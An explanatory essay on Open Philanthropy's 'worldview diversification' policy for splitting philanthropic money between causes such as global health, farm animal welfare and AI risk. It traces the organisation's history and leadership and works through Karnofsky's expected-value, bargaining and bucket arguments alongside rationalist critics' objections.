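# Open Philanthropy's worldview diversification and the rationalist objections to it

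## Who the funder and its critics are

Open Philanthropy is an American organisation that looks for causes and projects worth funding and recommends them to wealthy donors. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. It is the largest funder of work on the risks of artificial intelligence, and it also pays for malaria prevention, vaccine trials, better treatment of farmed chickens and campaigns to build more housing.

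Open Philanthropy deliberately divides its funding under a policy it set out in 2016 and calls worldview diversification. It puts significant resources behind each of several debatable sets of beliefs about how to do good, rather than staking everything on the cause its best guess favours. Its critics on AI, many of them from a community that began online and is known as the rationalists, think that this policy, or the judgement of the people who ran it, left AI risk with too little money or too little of the right kind of work.

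### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

In 2007 two hedge fund employees, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, wanted to give away a few thousand dollars a year and get the most for it. They could not learn from charity ratings whether clean water, sanitation or malaria nets would help more people in Africa. Foundations said little, and many charities resented the question. So they left their jobs and founded GiveWell, which publishes detailed research on charities with strong evidence behind them. Karnofsky told this story in *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours.

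Tuna and Moskovitz had the same problem on a larger scale, since they meant to give away billions over their lifetimes. In 2011 they were launching a foundation, Good Ventures. In Stanford PACS's 2026 interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna recalled that most people had told them to follow their passions, which had not helped them much. Instead of hiring foundation staff, they joined with GiveWell to create GiveWell Labs, a research project open to any cause in any country. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the team began to look beyond global health in 2013, at scientific research and at global catastrophic risks, which are threats such as engineered pandemics or uncontrolled AI that could kill a large part of humanity or permanently damage civilisation. The project became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and Open Philanthropy in 2019.

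By then it had separated from GiveWell, with effect from 1 June 2017. *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (Karnofsky, 2017) explained the split largely by the different kinds of work the two did. GiveWell wanted proof, while Open Philanthropy wanted causes that were important, neglected by others and tractable (open to progress), and was comfortable basing a grant on a debatable judgement. Karnofsky did not want Open Philanthropy's work to damage GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness. Open Philanthropy also chose to become a limited liability company rather than a charitable foundation. It gave up a tax deduction on its running costs so that its staff would be free to spend time on investments, advocacy groups and perhaps political contributions. The two organisations remain close. According to GiveWell (2017), in a page it has since updated, Hassenfeld sits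 on one organisation's board and Tuna on the other's.

Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy for its first years and shaped its thinking more than anyone else. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he writes that he came across the idea that advanced AI might be dangerous in 2007 and guessed that the experts had good reasons for not worrying. After getting to know the field, he decided that no group of experts was dealing with the question adequately, and he began to advocate funding work on it. Open Philanthropy began making AI grants in 2015.

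Karnofsky's successor, Alexander Berger, had co-founded GiveWell Labs with him and spent years in the other half of the organisation, working on US policy and global health. In 2021 Karnofsky asked Berger to join him as co-chief executive, to recognise how they already divided the work. Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that Berger led the work on "verifiable impact within our lifetimes" while he himself concentrated on the very long-run future. In July 2023 Berger became sole chief executive and Karnofsky became Director of AI Strategy, as Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*.

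Karnofsky left altogether in April 2024 to join the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he no longer had much to do with grants and wanted to end any confusion about this, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company. He joined that company, Anthropic, in January 2025, according to Wikipedia's article *Holden Karnofsky*. Critics of worldview diversification are largely disputing the arguments of Karnofsky, who also did the most to bring AI into the portfolio. When he left, Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, credited him with worldview diversification and with leading the organisation to put much more weight on catastrophic risks than it had at the start.

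The new name marked a change in the organisation's clients. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving 2025) says that it had worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and outsiders tended to treat the two as one. "Open" had also stood for publishing almost everything, including notes of nearly every conversation with an expert, a practice the staff gave up as their numbers grew. The organisation directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024 and over twice that in roughly the first ten months of 2025, and it turned its programmes into funds that any large donor can join (Coefficient Giving 2025). Good Ventures is still the main source of money for its AI work, though the staff now also advise dozens of other funders on AI safety, according to a 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

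### Who decides

Staff recommend grants, but the donors decide how to use their money. How much this matters depends on the size of the decision.

Who holds the money matters little for a single grant. A staff member finds a promising group, talks to it and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, an investigation of one to three months usually follows, then a fuller written case, which managers and leadership approve or reject. Approved recommendations then go to whoever holds the money, which may be the Good Ventures Foundation, for legal checks and formal approval. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, over 99.5% of staff-approved grants eventually received funding, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone.

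Staff below the leadership have also had considerable freedom in choosing grants. Under an early rule at Open Philanthropy, at least 90% of the grantmaking by a programme officer, the person in charge of a cause, had to be grants that Karnofsky and Tuna could easily imagine supporting if they knew more, but up to 40% could be grants they were not persuaded were good ideas. Up to 10% could go out with only basic checks.

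Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy is "not a foundation" and does not ultimately control how Tuna and Moskovitz distribute their wealth. At the end of 2022, the staff began work on a recommendation to the couple about how to split funds between the two main areas, Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks. Berger described the couple as deeply attentive to this advice. He also wrote that they had become more involved, so some choices the staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the donors' views.

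In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of sub-causes worth less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and, by default, stopped entering new causes. It wrote that the decision was "made by Good Ventures and not by the staff of Open Philanthropy". It cited its leaders' limited time and energy, and acknowledged that it was very likely leaving good opportunities unfunded.

The adviser and the donors are closely linked, though. Good Ventures had no employees of its own, according to Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Governance* page, and Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists four board members for the company that employs the grantmakers: Tuna (chair), Moskovitz, Hassenfeld and Berger. The distinction still helps sort the criticisms. Critics who think the AI grants went to the wrong groups mostly disagree with staff, except where Good Ventures ruled out a kind of work. Those who think AI should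 have had a much larger share of the total disagree with the two donors as well as their advisers. Tuna told Stanford PACS that her heart was in global health for most of her years in philanthropy, and that she did not at first feel the urgency her AI colleagues felt.

### Effective altruists and rationalists

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where time and money help others most. Comparing causes is a large part of what its members do, and they have not settled on one. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* shows that global health clearly led in the 2015 survey, while AI risk and animal welfare have risen steadily since the survey first asked about them. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that, for each cause listed in the 2024 survey, at least half of respondents thought it deserved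 significant resources or more. This is similar in spirit to Open Philanthropy's own practice, as one might expect given that in 2016 Karnofsky counted himself a member and called the movement the closest thing his organisation had to a natural "peer group".

The rationalists instead began by asking how to think clearly and avoid habitual errors in reasoning. Wikipedia's article *Rationalist community* describes a movement that formed around a few blogs, chiefly LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, and first became prominent in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its best-known figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has warned of catastrophe from AI since the 2000s, and many readers came to agree with him. They argue that machines far more capable than people are coming, that nobody knows how to make such machines pursue human goals, and that a failure could kill everyone. Anyone who accepts all three claims will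 find it hard to rank AI as one cause among several, because success in every other cause depends on humanity surviving AI.

Many effective altruists accept those steps as well, and the two groups have mixed from the beginning. According to the 2025 essay *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality*, by a long-standing effective altruist, a quarter of respondents to LessWrong's 2024 survey identify as effective altruists. In the effective altruists' own survey that year, 7% of respondents had found the movement through LessWrong, more than through GiveWell and the pledge organisation Giving What We Can combined. But most people who identify with one group do not identify with the other. The essay also repeats detractors' complaints that effective altruists care too much about image and respectability and too little about accuracy, and that rationalists prefer ideas to results.

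Some of that friction existed at Open Philanthropy early on. For a long time, Karnofsky gave little weight to one part of the effective altruist movement because its members seemed to reach very strange conclusions from simple logic without much investigation. He considered AI risk one of their odd preoccupations.

"Rationalist" is a loose label for the critics in this dispute. Some belong to both the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Others are effective altruists with no particular tie to LessWrong, who share Open Philanthropy's aims and much of its method but think it made errors in its calculations.

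### Four ideas the argument uses

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A grant with a 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, so it ranks above a grant that is certain to save 50. Open Philanthropy took up AI based on this kind of reasoning. Berger summarised the early thinking in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026): "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome."

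A cause has diminishing returns when each additional dollar does less good than the one before, usually because funders take the best opportunities first. The tenth laboratory working on a rare disease will probably add less than the first did. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy assumes logarithmic returns where it lacks clear data, meaning that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of the total spent there. The good done by the next dollar is then inversely proportional to that total, so halving the total doubles what the next dollar achieves.

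The staff used this rule after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending the Future Fund, a large new funder of work on catastrophic risks. They had expected the fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars. Its loss cut their forecast of future money for such work by more than half, so they now expected an extra dollar there to do more than twice as much good. Logarithmic returns are a default assumption that nobody has measured for AI safety, but much depends on it. A funder that accepts it will try to spread money until the last dollar does about as much good in one place as in another. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes this as the organisation's historical way of working within causes and "sometimes across" them.

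Longtermists judge grants mainly by their effect on the long-run future, while near-termists judge them by the good they do within roughly the next fifty years. If a grant prevents an engineered plague, a near-termist counts the people the plague would have killed, and a longtermist also counts the generations who would never have lived if it had ended humanity.

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach some stated level, such as transforming the economy. In 2020, a person with a short timeline might have expected this by 2030, and a person with a long one by 2080. Shorter timelines make work on AI risk look more urgent, and they also blur the line between longtermists and near-termists. If AI might kill everyone within fifteen years, a donor who cares only about people now alive has reason enough to fund work against it. Berger initially doubted that AI work was as important or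 as tractable as his colleagues thought. In the 2026 letter, he conceded that people with short timelines had been predicting events much more accurately than he had.

Some critics say Open Philanthropy gave too little money to AI, others that it misjudged how soon AI would become powerful and how dangerous it would be, and others that it gave its AI money to the wrong people. A critic can make any one of these complaints and reject the other two.

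## The case for dividing money between worldviews

Open Philanthropy's main defence of dividing its money is Karnofsky's December 2016 essay *Worldview Diversification*, which presents the argument for concentrating the money before answering it. Karnofsky calls rival sets of beliefs "worldviews". The beliefs may concern facts (can anyone predictably influence the far future?), morals (does a chicken's suffering matter?) or method (how far should a donor trust a calculation whose inputs are guesses?), and these are often hard to separate. One worldview favours proven charities for the world's poorest people, another favours helping farm animals, and another favours preventing global catastrophes.

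### Hens and malaria nets

GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, could prevent the loss of one year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to make food companies go cage-free spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. Karnofsky supposed that each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, which comes to 100 hen-years per dollar (200 × 2 × 0.25), or one cent per hen-year. On these figures, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets if a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a human's, and no good if hens do not suffer in any way that matters morally.

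A middle position doesn't help much. Someone who values a human 100 times as much as a hen still finds the campaigns 100 times as good as the nets. The two are equally good only if a human is worth about 10,000 hens, and it would be quite a coincidence if that were the right ratio.

A donor with perfect knowledge would probably find that one worldview was a far better guide than the rest. An uncertain donor could still put all their money behind the worldview with the highest expected value, even if another is more likely to be true. For example, a worldview with a 20% chance of being right is the better bet if following it would, were it right, do over 100 times as much good as following any other. If it would do 10,000 times as much good, a 1% chance is enough.

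Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral, meaning that it would accept a high chance of failure to raise the expected amount of good. This rules out the easiest defence of splitting the money between worldviews, which is that it is prudent, and Karnofsky does not use it. Investors diversify because they fear ruin, but a philanthropist does not go bankrupt when grants achieve nothing. Karnofsky has to show either that splitting the money does more good in expectation or that something besides the expected total matters.

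### Why a 1% chance was not enough

Holden Karnofsky's case depends largely on the donor being highly uncertain between worldviews and on funding for any one of them having steeply diminishing returns.

He was uncertain about more than facts, because he thought any of several worldviews might turn out to be the best one to act on if he and his colleagues reasoned better about what they already knew. Part of his evidence was that intelligent, reasonable people had heard the arguments for each worldview and still rejected it.

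Some people with similar doubts would still put all the money into the far future, even if the arguments for doing so were more than 99% likely to be misguided, because so much is at stake if the arguments are right. Suppose, for illustration, that work on the far future does a million times as much good as malaria nets if the arguments hold, and none if they fail. At a 1% chance it is still 10,000 times as good in expectation, and a sceptic would have to show that the chance was below one in a million to change the decision. Karnofsky objected that people who reason like this have no realistic possibility of changing their minds. That is slightly unfair, since they could also revise their estimate of the stakes, but ordinary doubts would never move them.

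He said that his own uncertainty was of a different kind, hard to model formally and probably close to "cluster thinking". He had explained that term two years earlier in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), using an imaginary choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does basic research towards space colonisation. A sequence thinker builds a single model, makes a best guess at each number in it and accepts the result. In the example, the space charity's score is reduced by 95% for speculation, then by 75% for doubts about competence, 80% for expert opinion and 95% for a poor track record. These reductions divide the score by 8,000, but it was so large to begin with that the space charity still ranks higher.

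A cluster thinker considers the recommendations of several perspectives, such as the calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar charities, and weights each recommendation by its robustness, which is roughly the chance that it would survive more information and better thinking. The weight of an uncertain perspective is therefore limited, however large the number it produces. A highly uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

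GiveWell defended this cap partly by describing how calculations with many steps go wrong. The economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, has ten steps, each of which he thought 50–80% likely. His estimate would be far too high if one step really had a probability of one in 100,000, or if he had overlooked an unlikely eleventh. Such mistakes tend to make unusual plans look better than they are. Successful forecasting systems also usually combine several models and stop any one of them from dominating. If one model's result differed from the others by a factor of ten billion, the most likely explanation would be a coding error.

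The cap allows Karnofsky to say in the 2016 essay that he thinks of the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark of expected value". The case for dividing the money depends heavily on that phrase, which expresses a judgement about method that a committed sequence thinker will not share. The cap also has odd results. GiveWell's post acknowledges that it can give a charity's apparent competence as much weight as the claim that a rival's goal is 200 billion times as important. But the cap isn't permanent. According to the post, critics could change Karnofsky's mind by making an argument less uncertain, which takes more than showing that it has no obvious flaw. Better evidence about AI could therefore justify a larger share for AI risk, while a bigger estimate of the stakes could not.

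### Ten worldviews and one budget

Karnofsky supported the second condition with a rough intuition about returns. He thought that tens of millions of dollars a year for about a decade could likely fund the best opportunities in an area such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, help the field grow and make other funders more likely to join. Beyond that point, he thought, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. He made an exception for some causes, such as cash transfers to the global poor, where he saw little sign of diminishing returns. Critics have since disputed his estimate for AI.

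He then imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the other nine. Suppose a certain sum of money does 5 units of good when spent on the best worldview and 1 unit when spent on any other, and that spending ten times as much on the best one only doubles the good it does. A donor with ten such sums would do 10 units of good by spending them all on the best worldview. Giving one sum to each worldview would do 5 units through the best and 9 through the others. That total of 14 is 40% more, even though the donor knows which worldview is best.

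Giving the leading worldview a larger share would do more good than an even split. The following calculation extends the example and is not Karnofsky's own. If ten times the money always does twice the good, then the good done is proportional to money raised to the power 0.301, because 10^0.301 = 2. The total is highest when the last dollar does equal good in every worldview, which requires giving each a share proportional to its value raised to the power 1/(1 − 0.301), or about 1.43. The leader's value of 5 becomes 10, and the others stay at 1. So the leader should get 10/19 of the budget, about 53%, and each of the others about 5%, for a total of roughly 15.7 units.

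The same formula gives very different advice when the leader is further ahead:

| Leader's advantage over each of the others | Good done if the leader gets everything | Good done by an even split | Leader's share in the best split | Good done by the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 10 | 14 | 53% | 15.7 |
| 10 times | 20 | 19 | 75% | 24.5 |
| 100 times | 200 | 109 | 98.8% | 201.7 |
| 1,000 times | 2,000 | 1,009 | 99.95% | 2,000.6 |

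Once the leading worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others, giving it all the money does more good than dividing the money evenly. At 1,000 times, the best split gives the other nine worldviews a combined total of about $46,000 out of every $100 million, and does 0.03% more good than giving the leader everything. The result is similar under the logarithmic returns that Open Philanthropy later used as its default. A donor who was the only funder in every field would then divide the money in proportion to value, and the leader would still get 99.1%.

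Karnofsky concedes that the expected-value argument holds only for worldviews of reasonably similar value, and that opportunities better by orders of magnitude would likely outweigh diminishing returns. This is a problem for his own opening example. If there is a 1% chance that a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, the campaigns are 100 times as good as the nets in expectation, so maximizing expected value would leave almost nothing for the nets. Only cluster thinking puts the two close enough in value to justify a substantial split.

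He also replies, in a footnote, that the estimates probably contain mistakes. Suppose that one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. An even split is certain to fund the valuable one and yields at least 1,008 units. Putting everything behind the apparent leader yields about 208 on average, so the even split does nearly five times as well. But this result depends on every worldview being equally likely to be the valuable one, which makes their expected values almost equal. The apparent leader has an expected value of 104 units, against about 101 for each of the others. The example does give a reason to believe that worldviews are of similar value, which the bare assertion did not. It will not persuade anyone who thinks that AI risk is most likely to be the valuable one.

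Diminishing returns can justify splitting money within a single moral theory. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total happiness might fund AI safety until the best grants are gone and then turn to poverty, without doubting utilitarianism. But as the philosopher Michael Plant (2022) pointed out in *Wheeling and dealing*, diminishing returns do not explain why someone torn between two moral theories should give money to both. Karnofsky was unsure how much sense it made to add up good across worldviews, some of which might be incommensurable, with no common unit for comparing them.

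### A deal made before anyone was rich

Karnofsky's other main argument does not rely on a common unit. He imagines worldviews as people with different values that no amount of learning or reflection would change. Some care about animals as deeply as they care about humans, and others do not care about animals at all. They negotiate before knowing how much money each will have. He suggests they might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more than the others will put some money into the causes most important to each of them, up to some point of diminishing returns.

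Karnofsky's argument adapts the veil of ignorance, a device best known from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the principles of a just society without knowing their own talents, tastes or convictions. Karnofsky's people know their convictions, and the only thing they don't know is who will be rich, so they are in effect buying insurance for their causes. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification*, a shorter version of Karnofsky's essay on the foundation's website, instead describes friends with lottery tickets who agree that a winner should spend some of the money on what each of them wants.

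Diminishing returns make the bargain attractive. Karnofsky estimates that the person who gets rich does only half as much for their favourite cause as they could have without the deal, while everyone else does far better. If there are ten people with equal chances of wealth and no other money, the figures from the earlier example apply. Without a deal, each person has a one-in-ten chance of doing 2 units of good for their favourite cause, an average of 0.2. With an even split, each is sure of 1 unit, five times as much. Everyone measures the gain by their own values, so nobody has to decide how many hens are worth one child. The argument holds even if one person insists that their cause is 1,000 times as important as all the others combined.

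However, someone whose cause has no diminishing returns gains nothing from the bargain. If ten times the money does ten times the good, a one-in-ten chance of the whole fortune does as much good, on average, as a guaranteed tenth of it. This applies to anyone who thinks AI risk could absorb the entire fortune without diminishing returns.

It is also unclear who the parties to the bargain are meant to be. If they are real people with different values, there are very many of them, and some care most about opera, their church or their country. Open Philanthropy never proposed to fund all of these. It chooses the parties itself by funding the worldviews it finds highly plausible. People with other values are not reciprocating either, and nobody expects a billionaire who loves opera to pay for cage-free campaigns in return.

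The parties could instead be different sides of the donor. NunoSempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, doubted that a donor has such sides. In the discussion below his post, he pointed out that Open Philanthropy had a sole funder: "It's one guy." The fortune belongs to a couple, but this doesn't undermine his point. He thought a funder would probably do better to reflect on how much he valued different outcomes and then pursue the greatest total value. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, answered that one person may subscribe to several worldviews, and that dividing the money resembled the process he would go through internally if asked to set those values. Ngo also thought the division would protect the money for farm animals if the people worried about AI became more alarmed every year and were completely wrong.

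Ngo's reading fits the essay better, because Karnofsky wrote that in choosing between worldviews, "we're choosing which sorts of people we most identify and sympathize with". Philosophers have since tried to make the idea exact. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe Open Philanthropy's rationale as "somewhat imprecise" and work out a theory in which imaginary representatives of moral theories bargain over a person's resources.

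But if the parties are all in one person's head, it matters what they disagree about. Coefficient Giving, restating the policy under its new name, stresses that values are not empirical facts, that thoughtful people with the same evidence can disagree about them, and that no worldview clearly wins on neutral grounds. This describes the dispute over hens well but the dispute over AI less well, because much of the latter is about facts: how soon powerful systems will arrive, how dangerous they will be and whether grants can make them safer. People who disagree about facts can look for evidence, and the side it proves wrong should give up its share. Some disagreements over AI would remain, such as how much future generations count. The veil of ignorance applies to those, but it gives much less support to splitting money over a disputed forecast.

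Another difficulty is that no such bargain ever took place. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised this objection to Rawls in *The Original Position* (1973), writing that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. A court cannot fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday because you would have accepted that price on Monday. A donor who becomes convinced that AI risk matters far more than anything else is in a similar position. He never agreed to the bargain, though he might have when he knew less.

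The objection is weaker here than it was against Rawls, because nobody is forcing Tuna and Moskovitz to do anything. They can adopt the rule simply because they think it fair. Dworkin accepts that an imaginary agreement can draw attention to a solution's fairness, though reasons separate from the agreement must show that the solution is fair. If two poker players find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short, one may say that the other would have agreed beforehand to throw in the hand, meaning that this is obviously the fair and sensible solution.

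The best reason to divide the money between worldviews is that Moskovitz has it through luck. An early stake in Facebook made him rich but gave him no special insight into the moral standing of chickens, so it seems presumptuous to let his best guess decide where billions of dollars go. Good Ventures similarly calls diversification the ethical course because it reflects "an agreement we would have made before we knew we'd have outsized resources". One objection is that this agreement is fair to people who hold opinions about hens, malaria and the future, while the money is supposed to help the hens, the children and the people not yet born. If these beneficiaries made the agreement without knowing which of them they would be, they would have reason to want the money spent wherever it did the most good overall, which again means relying on the expected-value calculation. Karnofsky says in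 a footnote that he could imagine extending the exercise to animals, but he does not pursue it. He claims only that the argument is a generally good heuristic, especially for a donor with no solid way of comparing the good done by different options.

### Option value, learning and reputation

The essay's remaining arguments are practical. Working in many causes means hiring people who know them. Karnofsky thought it very possible that in ten years some worldview other than his best guess at the time would look much stronger than the rest, and Open Philanthropy would then be glad to have staff who could quickly spend more on it. Those ten years have now passed, and Berger's concession about AI timelines suggests that the precaution was sensible.

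Funding a range of causes would also make the organisation useful to more donors. Karnofsky believed that many people shared fundamentally similar values to his own but had different best guesses about causes such as scientific research and catastrophic risks. An organisation that worked only on its own best guess would mainly help donors who agreed with it. The organisation's figures for 2024 and 2025 show that outside donors have since provided substantial funding, though it is not known how much of this was due to the range of causes.

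He also expected the staff to learn by comparing fields. They can see what a field with hardly any established organisations is missing by looking at one that has many. Work on criminal justice reform, which Open Philanthropy chose largely because progress looked possible, can produce results to learn from within a few years, while work on catastrophic risks may offer little feedback for decades. Programme officers from different fields also bring different working styles.

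Dividing the money also makes the organisation's record easier to judge. Karnofsky thought that the AI grants, like many others, would more likely than not have no impact. If all the money went into one long shot, a complete failure would reveal little about whether the reasoning had been good, and a success might be luck. If the money were split among ten independent causes, each with, say, a 10% chance of a major success, there would be a 65% chance of at least one. Failure in all ten would then be some evidence of bad judgement. Karnofsky put only limited weight on this argument, because Open Philanthropy was still making only a small number of bets and reasoned about them in similar ways.

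He added that reporters and other outsiders sometimes questioned the organisation's motives for funding unconventional work, and that they could judge its values more accurately when some of its causes were easier to understand. Variety also kept the job interesting and helped with recruitment, though he didn't think morale could justify the policy by itself.

These are good reasons to have a presence in several fields, but much weaker reasons to divide the money in any particular way. Karnofsky estimated that a cause needed one full-time specialist and part of the time of one to three colleagues, and that more staff usually added little. A funder could maintain such teams and keep its options open while giving most of its grants to a single cause.

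### Who should diversify, and by how much

Karnofsky recommends the policy to relatively large funders, especially those that could transform several fields. He does not recommend it to an individual who gives $100 a year, or even $100,000. A donor on that scale is too small to exhaust the good opportunities in a field, so diminishing returns give no reason to spread the money. Nor does he recommend it to anyone who is highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest, as many of the rationalist critics are. Someone who is sure that AI threatens everyone's survival, and that money can reduce the danger, can accept the essay's reasoning and still put everything into AI, because they do not share Karnofsky's uncertainty.

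The essay gives no formula for the shares, and its definition of diversification does not require equal ones. In 2016, Open Philanthropy funded each cause until returns fell steeply or the money would clearly do more good elsewhere. Staff compared grants with giving cash to poor people where they could. Otherwise they used rules of thumb, such as whether a grant was reasonably likely to strengthen an important part of the field. They accepted "reasonably strong" opportunities in causes that seemed especially promising or neglected, and looked for "very strong" ones in the others.

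At that stage Open Philanthropy had enough money to make every grant that met these standards. Funding work to help hens did not yet mean turning down a good AI grant, so the policy sacrificed little, whichever worldview one judged it by. Karnofsky called the approach far from ideal and invited suggestions for a more systematic one, which he and his colleagues hoped to work on during the following year.

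## How the money was to be divided

In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky argued for funding several worldviews but left open how much each should get. In January 2018, Open Philanthropy published his tentative answer in an update on how it chose between causes. He described a procedure for dividing the money and gave rough forecasts of the result.

### One measure for every grant, or several

Under what Karnofsky called the default approach, a funder picks one measure of good, such as lives improved per dollar, and applies it to every possible grant. Staff make a grant if it scores better than the last dollar they would otherwise spend, and save the money if it does not. Open Philanthropy had assumed something like this in its earlier writing on whether to give now or later.

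When grants are compared on a single measure, moral uncertainty is included in the calculation as a number. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a human's, and a 50% chance that they count for nothing. In expectation, a chicken then counts 0.5% as much as a human. Helping 300,000 chickens is worth as much as helping 1,500 people, so a grant that does this ranks above one that helps 1,000 people, while a grant that helps only 100,000 chickens ranks below it.

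Helping hens is so cheap that Karnofsky saw a strong chance that this method would put nearly all the money into animals. If the calculation also included future generations, nearly all of it would go to them instead. He doubted that the rival moral views could be measured in a common unit, and he thought the method assumed an answer to the question in dispute. Some people put humans first because they distrust calculations that rest on guesses about the moral weight of a chicken, and Open Philanthropy could hardly answer them fairly by running such a calculation. A practical worry was that very few groups worked on animal welfare with a close eye on cost-effectiveness, so Open Philanthropy would be tying its reputation with other donors to one small and unusual field.

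Karnofsky's alternative was to divide the capital into buckets and manage each by the standards of one worldview. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, a shorter version for general readers, asks them to imagine each bucket as a person with different values. Staff would compare a grant only with the weakest grant that the same bucket would otherwise fund, so a malaria grant would not have to beat an AI grant in another bucket.

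Open Philanthropy therefore gave up a single benchmark. This suited the way it worked, since the specialist who understands a grant to a chicken welfare group usually knows little about pandemics. But the change moved the hardest decision from the individual grants to the sizes of the buckets.

### The three main buckets

Karnofsky based the buckets on two disagreements, over whether animals count morally and whether to judge grants by their effects on the distant future. Combining the possible answers gives four worldviews. He merged the two longtermist ones because people who care about the distant future would fund much the same work whether or not they think animals count.

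In the longtermist bucket, creating a happy person counts for a good deal, at least 1% as much as raising someone from low to high well-being. The longtermist is also willing to claim that philanthropy today can affect how large and how happy a distant civilisation will be. Karnofsky thought the best work for this bucket was mostly on global catastrophic risks, though he also mentioned peace between the major powers and better government decisions.

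The near-termist, human-centred bucket has a time horizon of about 50 years. In another version, it includes future generations but caps the benefit to them at 10 to 100 times the number of people now alive. The bucket gives no weight to animals. Karnofsky thought a reasonable person might exclude them out of distrust for explicit estimates of moral weight, or out of a belief that people have special obligations to other people. He did not defend the exclusion by claiming that animals lack consciousness, because he thought no evidence could justify much confidence in that.

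The near-termist, animal-inclusive bucket has the same time horizon. Under its assumptions, most of the fish, birds and mammals that a funder could help cheaply have at least 1% of the moral weight of a human.

Work on AI could in principle belong to more than one bucket. Karnofsky noted that a large enough risk would be worth reducing just for the sake of people alive today. But he listed AI among the longtermist causes, so the money available for it depended mainly on the size of that bucket.

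### Outlier opportunities

Karnofsky also objected that the default approach would pass up rare bargains. He imagined dividing $100 million between cage-free campaigns and GiveWell's top charities. In his example, the campaigns improve 1,000 years of chicken life per dollar, and the charities improve one year of human life by the same amount for $500. If a chicken's year counts 0.5% as much as a human's, a dollar spent on the campaigns is worth five human years. That is 2,500 times what it would achieve at the charities, so all the money goes to the campaigns.

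Then someone finds a promising treatment for a rare disease. It would improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million, and nobody else will pay for it. At two years per dollar, it is 1,000 times as good as the top charities but only 40% as good as the campaigns. A funder following the default approach would turn it down.

Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for paying for the treatment anyway. His "outlier opportunities" principle was that a funder who finds two worldviews highly plausible should give up an ordinary amount of good according to one to do an extraordinary amount according to the other. The trade is attractive on his figures, because moving $1 million away from the hens takes 1% of their budget. To someone who counts only humans, the treatment does ten times as much good as giving the entire $100 million to GiveWell's charities, which would improve 200,000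 years of life.

Deciding what counts as an outlier is harder. Karnofsky suggested that the first money spent under any worldview might often qualify, up to the sum a funder needs to hire staff, explore the field, make the very best grants and advise other donors. He admitted that this was highly debatable in any particular case. The argument also justifies only a modest programme for each worldview. A donor who leans towards longtermism would have reason to fund the most exceptional near-term grants, but not to reserve half the money for near-term work.

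### What sets the size of a bucket

The simplest solution is to make the buckets equal. Karnofsky started with this, although he called it "blunt and unprincipled", and then considered reasons to depart from it.

One basis for dividing the money is credence, meaning how likely a worldview is to be right. He suggested estimating the probability that a person would endorse each worldview after reflecting at length, and giving the worldview that share of the money.

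Dividing the money by credence ignores how much good the money could do if a worldview is right, which Karnofsky called the "total value at stake". Suppose that worldview A has an 80% chance of being right and worldview B has a 20% chance, but that B's giving opportunities, if B is right, are 1,000 times as good as A's would be if A is right. Dividing by credence gives B 20% of the money. An expected-value calculation gives B everything, because B scores 200 (0.2 × 1,000) and A scores 0.8. Karnofsky expected to compromise by giving B a share between these two, but he did not say how large it should be. The midpoint is 60%, but the framework gives no reason to prefer that to 30% or 90%. A critic who wants far more money for AI and a defender of the existing budget could therefore both claim to be following the framework.

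Karnofsky also wanted money to move between buckets as people learned more, and suggested that the imaginary people who hold the worldviews might make deals. For example, longtermist buckets could get more than their original share if the risk that civilisation permanently collapses in the next 100 years seems to be above X%, and near-termist buckets could get more if it seems to be below Y%. He thought some choice of X and Y would benefit both sides in expectation, but gave no figures.

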